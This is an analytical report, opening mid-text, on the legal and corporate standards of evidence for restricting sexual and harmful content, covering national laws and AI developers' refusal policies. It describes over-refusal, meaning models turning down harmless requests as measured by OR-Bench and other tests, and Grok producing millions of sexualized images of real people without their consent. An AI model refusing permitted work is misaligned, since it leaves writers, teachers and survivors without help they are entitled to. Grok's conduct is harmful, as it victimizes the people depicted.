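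The European Commission proposed a stricter directive in February 2024, partly to deal with AI. In June 2025 Parliament voted for a version that would also criminalize AI systems designed to produce CSAM, and then began negotiating a final text with the member states.

### Japan

Japan banned the production and distribution of child pornography in 1999 but did not ban possession until it amended the law in 2014. The amended law punishes anyone who keeps it to satisfy a sexual interest with up to a year in prison or a fine of up to one million yen. People had a year to dispose of what they owned. The law covers photographs and other depictions of real children, but legislators left out manga, animation and computer graphics of fictional children.

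Their main reason was that the law exists to protect the rights of real children, and a drawn character has none. Publishers and manga artists also argued that a ban would threaten free expression in a large industry, since police would have to judge how old a character looked. They added that nobody had shown that drawings lead to abuse. An earlier bill would have required the government to study whether manga and animation were connected with violations of children's rights, and to consider restrictions after three years. Artists feared this would lead to a ban, and legislators dropped it.

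Some drawings are still illegal despite the exclusion. Japan's criminal code forbids distributing obscene material, and in 2007 the Supreme Court upheld a publisher's conviction over a manga whose characters were all fictional. Tokyo also restricts sales to minors of manga that glorify incest or illegal sex. The rule addresses the same concern as section 106 of the British Act, but adults can still buy the books. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that computer graphics copied from photographs of a real girl counted as child pornography, so an AI image of a real child would probably count too.

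### What each system demands as proof

The table shows what proof each legal system requires and the result in one case, in which a man generates a realistic sexual image of an invented minor and shows it to nobody.

| System | Proof needed for a restriction | The private image |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None for obscene material, otherwise a strong and direct link to harm | Possession protected in three states if the image is obscene, unsettled elsewhere |
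| Canada | A reasoned apprehension of harm | Possibly lawful, if he alone created and holds it |
| United Kingdom | Some evidence of possible harm, or a moral aim within Strasbourg's margin | A crime |
| European Union | A foreseeable risk, for platforms' duties | Each country may decide, if no material showing a real child went into it |
| Japan | A real child, for child pornography; none for obscene material | Lawful to keep |

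Every government had much the same inconclusive studies, so differences in the evidence do not explain these results. Legislators in Canada and Britain may act while researchers still disagree about the harm. In the United States, the material remains protected when the evidence is inconclusive, unless it is obscene. Japan's law on child pornography applies only when a real child is involved, so it does not depend on these studies.

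Both ways of handling uncertainty can keep a law or a freedom in place indefinitely. An American government might need years of research to show the link that Kennedy asked for, and it is hard to say what finding would make a Canadian or British legislator's apprehension unreasonable. If a good study found that synthetic images reduced abuse, ministers could still appeal to morals, as they did for section 107. The study that Japan's legislators dropped in 2014 would at least have required someone to investigate the question.

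## How AI developers justify restrictions on what their models produce

AI companies rarely have to defend their decisions to train models to refuse requests, whereas a government that restricts speech on weak evidence may have to defend its reasons in court. Outsiders therefore mostly learn a company's reasons from the policies it chooses to publish.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version sorts the content OpenAI wants its models to withhold into three groups (OpenAI, 2025).

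| Group | Main contents | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors, real or fictional | None |
| Restricted | Detailed instructions for weapons or crimes, private information, political messages designed to manipulate a particular group | Translating, summarizing or otherwise reworking material that the user supplies |
| Sensitive | Erotica, extreme gore, hateful content, praise for violent extremism | The same, and some educational, medical or historical contexts |

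The ban on sexual content involving minors still let a model discuss abuse in non-graphic educational settings, or respond to someone's own account of it, provided it kept a factual tone. OpenAI gave no reason for the ban. It said only that it prohibited nothing else, to give users as much freedom as possible. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI counts creating CSAM among "critical and high severity harms", along with terrorism and biological weapons, but that doesn't explain why the ban covers a story about invented people. Legal duty explains only part of it, because a serious novel about abuse is not obscene under American law.

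OpenAI does not seem to have based this ban on the harm each output would add. It let models rework restricted material that a user supplied, reasoning that the user already had it and other software could do the same job. In the refusal formula, s is then close to 1. The same argument would apply to prohibited text that a user pasted in, but models had to refuse to rework it.

Some of the other rules did come with reasons. OpenAI barred political messages aimed at manipulating a group, such as young Britons worried about money, because its models were becoming more persuasive. The harm is diffuse, since no voter could show that one message had changed her vote. OpenAI's reason for refusing people who reveal a criminal purpose has little to do with consequences. A model could calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who merely asked, but not for someone who said they planned to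 build one. Any calculator gives the same answer, so the refusal prevents very little, but OpenAI reasoned that helping would implicitly endorse the crime.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults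 that users and developers can change.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the most basic commitments unchanged between the two versions, including the ban on creating CSAM. But when OpenAI explains the purpose of its fixed rules, it now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law. Protecting privacy and obeying the law don't require evidence about what viewers do later, because a person whose address leaks is an identifiable victim and a legal duty applies whether or not anyone gets hurt. Mowshowitz thinks the change is bad. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases, which include most requests that harm nobody in particular.

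### Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic

Google limits what its Gemini app produces to avoid real-world harm and offence, according to its guidelines for the app. It does not want Gemini to produce pornography or gratuitous violence, even in fiction. Google's separate policy on prohibited uses allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the benefit to the public outweighs the harm. Weighing benefit against harm resembles the last part of the Canadian *Oakes* test, except that Google does the weighing itself and doesn't publish its decisions.

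In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described a leaked internal document of more than 200 pages that Meta's staff used to decide what its chatbots could acceptably produce. It allowed a chatbot to argue that one race was less intelligent than another, and to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said the passages about children were mistakes and removed them. If Meta had published the standards, people would probably have objected much sooner.

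xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the most permissive of the five. Its acceptable use policy leaves users free to do as they see fit if they obey the law and don't harm people, though it forbids sexualizing children and depicting real people pornographically. The instructions it published for its chatbot, Grok, placed no restrictions on fictional sexual content about adults, even with dark or violent themes.

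Anthropic's usage policy bars sexually explicit material in general, and sexualizing minors even in fiction or role play. The company explains much of its reasoning to its model, Claude, during training. According to The Verge, creating CSAM is one of a few things that Claude must never do. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads this work, has said in interviews that a model that understands the reasons for a rule should apply it better to new cases. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. A model that uses judgement might help a novelist whom a fixed rule would turn away, but outsiders will find it harder to predict what it will refuse.

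The table sorts the reasons that the companies give.

| Reason | Example | Would evidence about what people do afterwards matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | OpenAI's rule that models comply with local law | No |
| Harm to a real person | xAI's ban on pornographic depictions of real people | No |
| Statistical harm | OpenAI's rule against detailed weapons instructions | Yes |
| Endorsement | OpenAI's refusal to help someone who reveals a criminal purpose | No |
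| Reputation | OpenAI's aim of protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" | Only if it changed public opinion |
| Taste | Google's aim of avoiding offence | No |
| None given | OpenAI's ban on sexual fiction about minors; Anthropic's ban on explicit material | Nobody can tell |

The risk to a company's reputation is a poor guide to how much harm an output does, as the criticism of Google over Gemini's images of Nazi soldiers suggests. A company that mainly wants to avoid embarrassment will restrict whatever shocks people, whether or not it is harmful.

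Statistical harm can justify refusing requests that are almost all innocent. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* that the limits apply even if a teenager's question "appears harmless". OpenAI is prepared to turn away teenagers who hunt or are writing a school essay because it can't identify the few who are dangerous.

When a company gives no reason for a restriction, nobody knows what evidence ought to change its mind. In February 2025 OpenAI embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that people should be able to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions, but it is hard to tell whether a restriction is arbitrary without knowing its purpose. The ban on sexual fiction about minors is easy to defend on several grounds, but its boundaries depend on which one a company relies on. If the reason is that such a depiction is wrong in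 itself, the ban should apply to everyone. If the reason is that a model can't distinguish a survivor writing her memoir from an offender, a company could make an exception once it could reliably tell them apart.

### Erotica for verified adults

OpenAI has continued to restrict erotica after it stopped stating support for the restriction. In the 2025 Spec, it said that many people had asked for a "grown-up mode" since the Spec's first version in May 2024, and that it was exploring how to offer one while still refusing sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. It also allowed itself to vary the erotica rule by product or by a user's age. OpenAI therefore did not regard erotica for adults as wrong in itself.

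On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, on the principle that OpenAI should treat adults like adults. When people criticized the plan, he replied that OpenAI was not the world's elected moral police and compared the change to age limits on R-rated films. By December the company was aiming for early 2026. In March 2026 it postponed the launch, saying that other work took priority, and the Financial Times then reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. In September Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date and that the existing limits remained.

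OpenAI's advisers had raised concerns that users might become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors might get in, according to the Wall Street Journal. At one point the company's age-prediction software was classifying about 12 per cent of minors as adults. At that rate, a service with ten million teenage users would admit 1.2 million of them.

Emotional dependence and the risk to minors are separate concerns from normalization, since neither depends on readers treating other people worse. Emotional dependence mainly harms the user, and Mill would not let a state coerce people for their own good. A company may still decline to sell something it thinks is bad for its customers. The risk to minors is statistical, and it shrinks as age checks improve, so it justifies a delay better than a permanent ban.

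### Grok and pictures of real people

In late December 2025, X, the social network xAI owned, made it easy for any user to have Grok edit a picture somebody else had posted. Many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days and estimated that about three million of the total were sexualized, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images posted over nine days were sexualized images of women.

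The two estimates differ partly because people define "sexualized" differently. The campaign group counted people in swimwear and did not check the original photographs or the users' requests, so it could not determine how many of the people shown had consented. But even a small fraction of either total would be a very large number of victims.

Musk first responded that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers, and the British prime minister's office called this insulting to victims. On 14 January X said it had taken technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block people from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Musk wrote that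 Grok should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones, in line with R-rated films.

By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop on 16 January, and the European Commission opened its own inquiry ten days later. None of these authorities had to predict what viewers might do, because the women in the pictures could complain.

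The changes to Grok were incomplete. Reuters reporters later uploaded photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok for sexualized versions, often warning that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests. xAI's written policy had forbidden pornographic depictions of real people for about a year, so a reader of the policy would have expected Grok to refuse the worst requests.

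### May a company act on weaker evidence than a state?

Nobody thinks xAI needed proof of a wider social effect before it stopped Grok from undressing strangers. It is less obvious what evidence a developer needs before refusing requests that harm no identifiable person. Defenders of such refusals argue that a developer can act on weaker evidence than a state:

1. A developer is not a censor, because it does not punish anyone.
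2. It produces the content itself, and nobody has to produce what they find objectionable.
3. A refusal costs the user little, because she can use another model or write the text herself.

The claim that a developer is not a censor is largely true. American courts demand strong evidence from the government partly because it can imprison people, which a developer cannot do. But the claim fails if officials pressured the developer into refusing. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. If a government threatens a developer until its model stops writing a certain kind of story, the government should have to meet the standard of evidence that courts apply to it.

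Unlike a social network, an AI developer can claim that it produces the content it restricts. A ghostwriter can turn down a racist joke without citing a study on the effects of racist jokes. But a ghostwriter has a few clients, and a developer's claim to the same freedom weakens as its models become more like infrastructure. OpenAI expects AI to become as basic to society as the internet's infrastructure. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concludes that the company should limit intellectual freedom only with rules that are necessary for the broad range of people who will use its models. It adds that if OpenAI trained models to obey only instructions it thought good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

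How much a refusal hurts a user depends on who she is and what alternatives she has. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and its main competitors often refuse the same requests. OpenAI relies on the market to discourage businesses that build on its models from restricting their users too much. That can work when refusals annoy many customers, but a company loses little when its refusals affect only a small group.

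Writers, teachers and survivors of abuse are more likely than most people to be in such a group. A teacher may want examples of propaganda for a lesson, and OpenAI allows this if the model puts them in context. The 2025 Spec lets a survivor describe what happened to her, but a non-graphic reply in a factual tone may not help much with a memoir. OpenAI could answer that it cannot verify who she is, which is a good reason for the rule, though the burden on her may still be significant. OpenAI makes the same point about political persuasion. If a model agreed to tailor arguments to the user, someone could pretend to be the person he wanted to manipulate and get arguments designed for that person.

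Refusals may also prevent little, because people can download open-weight models, run them on their own computers and retrain them to stop refusing. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz asks whether capable open models make the Spec irrelevant. The Grok case suggests that they do not. Apps for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, yet Grok produced millions of sexualized images once X put the tool beside every picture. Many users evidently would not have bothered to find another source. A developer can also have a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on results, just as George the chemist might have a reason to turn down a job that somebody else will take.

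The argument therefore gives developers some latitude, but much less to a dominant company whose refusals burden people with serious purposes. A developer that relies on the claim that refusals impose little burden should also have to show it, because it can measure that burden much more easily than p.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers measure wrongful refusals, or "over-refusal", by sending a model harmless requests and counting how many it turns down. The results depend heavily on which requests they choose.

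Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 refused 0.07 per cent of the harmless requests in its tests, compared with 0.45 per cent for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. In January 2026 its researchers described a new filter, meant to block people seeking help with dangerous weapons, that refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. At a billion requests a day, that would be 500,000 refusals. These could be spread evenly across users, at one in every 2,000 requests, but they could also all fall on biology teachers and researchers. If that group sent one request in every thousand, the filter would be refusing half of theirs.

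Models wrongly refuse far more often on tests that use borderline requests. For OR-Bench, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, Justin Cui and colleagues generated 80,000 harmless requests that sound harmful. On the hardest thousand or so, some models refused fewer than a tenth and others more than nine-tenths. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. So the models of that time differed mostly in how cautious they were, and much less in how well they could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cui and colleagues picked the hardest requests because other models had refused them, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users meet a wrongful refusal.

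SpeechMap, a project that an anonymous developer launched in 2025, tests whether models will write about contentious political subjects. According to TechCrunch, Grok 3 complied with 96.2 per cent of its requests, compared with an average of 71.3 per cent for all models. Not every refusal is wrong, since some requests ask for arguments that many people would find hateful. Grok also shows why a developer shouldn't aim only to refuse less, since a few months later the same company's chatbot was generating images of strangers undressed.

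None of these figures measures how a refusal affects the person who receives it. For *Let Them Down Easy* (2025), Mingqian Zheng and colleagues showed 480 people different responses to risky requests. Partial answers that gave general information without usable detail cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Whether the user had a good motive made almost no difference.

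### Narrower tools than refusal

A developer can often reduce a risk without refusing. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to give the most helpful answer it safely could instead of simply complying or refusing. OpenAI gives the example of a request for a steamy story about two people on a train, which the model can write without the explicit parts. Leaving material out works well for a recipe or an ordinary love story, but not for a writer who needs the omitted part.

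Age checks suit material that a developer thinks is acceptable only for adults. In its principles for users under 18, OpenAI puts teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, so adults can have more freedom than teenagers. But some teenagers get through the checks, and an adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager has to prove her age with a selfie or an identity document.

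A developer can change a model's default behavior without refusing anyone's request. OpenAI separates hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults, which users and developers can change. Defaults suit harms that come from the overall pattern of a model's outputs, such as a tendency to draw surgeons as men. A developer could treat dark fiction similarly, with a cautious default that verified adults can change.

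A developer can address harm that comes from volume by watching accounts. OpenAI notes that spam and scams are hard to prevent through a model's answers because the harm depends on how people use the text, so it deals with them mainly at the system level. The same approach would catch someone who posts thousands of hostile messages under invented names, without stopping anyone from writing a single insult for a character in a play. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break the rules may lose access. Enforcing those rules requires the company to monitor what people write, which may worry a survivor more than a refusal would.

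OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announces a new tool for detecting CSAM, along with interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help. Some people who ask for such material may be looking for a reason to stop. Researchers would have to follow what people do afterwards to find out whether the interventions prevent more abuse than a plain refusal.

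Publishing reasons has very few drawbacks for a company. OpenAI argues that if a model's only rule were to "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate which content it should refuse. People can also debate a rule much more usefully when they know the reason for it. For each restriction, a company could state whether the basis is law, a real victim, a statistical risk or its own judgement of what is wrong, and what would lead it to reconsider.

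Outside audits could check how companies apply their rules. When OpenAI published its reasoning in March 2026, it also released a set of tests that measure how closely its models follow the Spec. These tests can show whether a model breaks a rule, but not whether the rule turns away too many people. To assess that, auditors would need to read real refusals, with users' identities removed. If they read 1,000 chosen at random and judged 300 to be mistaken, they could estimate that 30 per cent of all refusals were mistaken, give or take three points.
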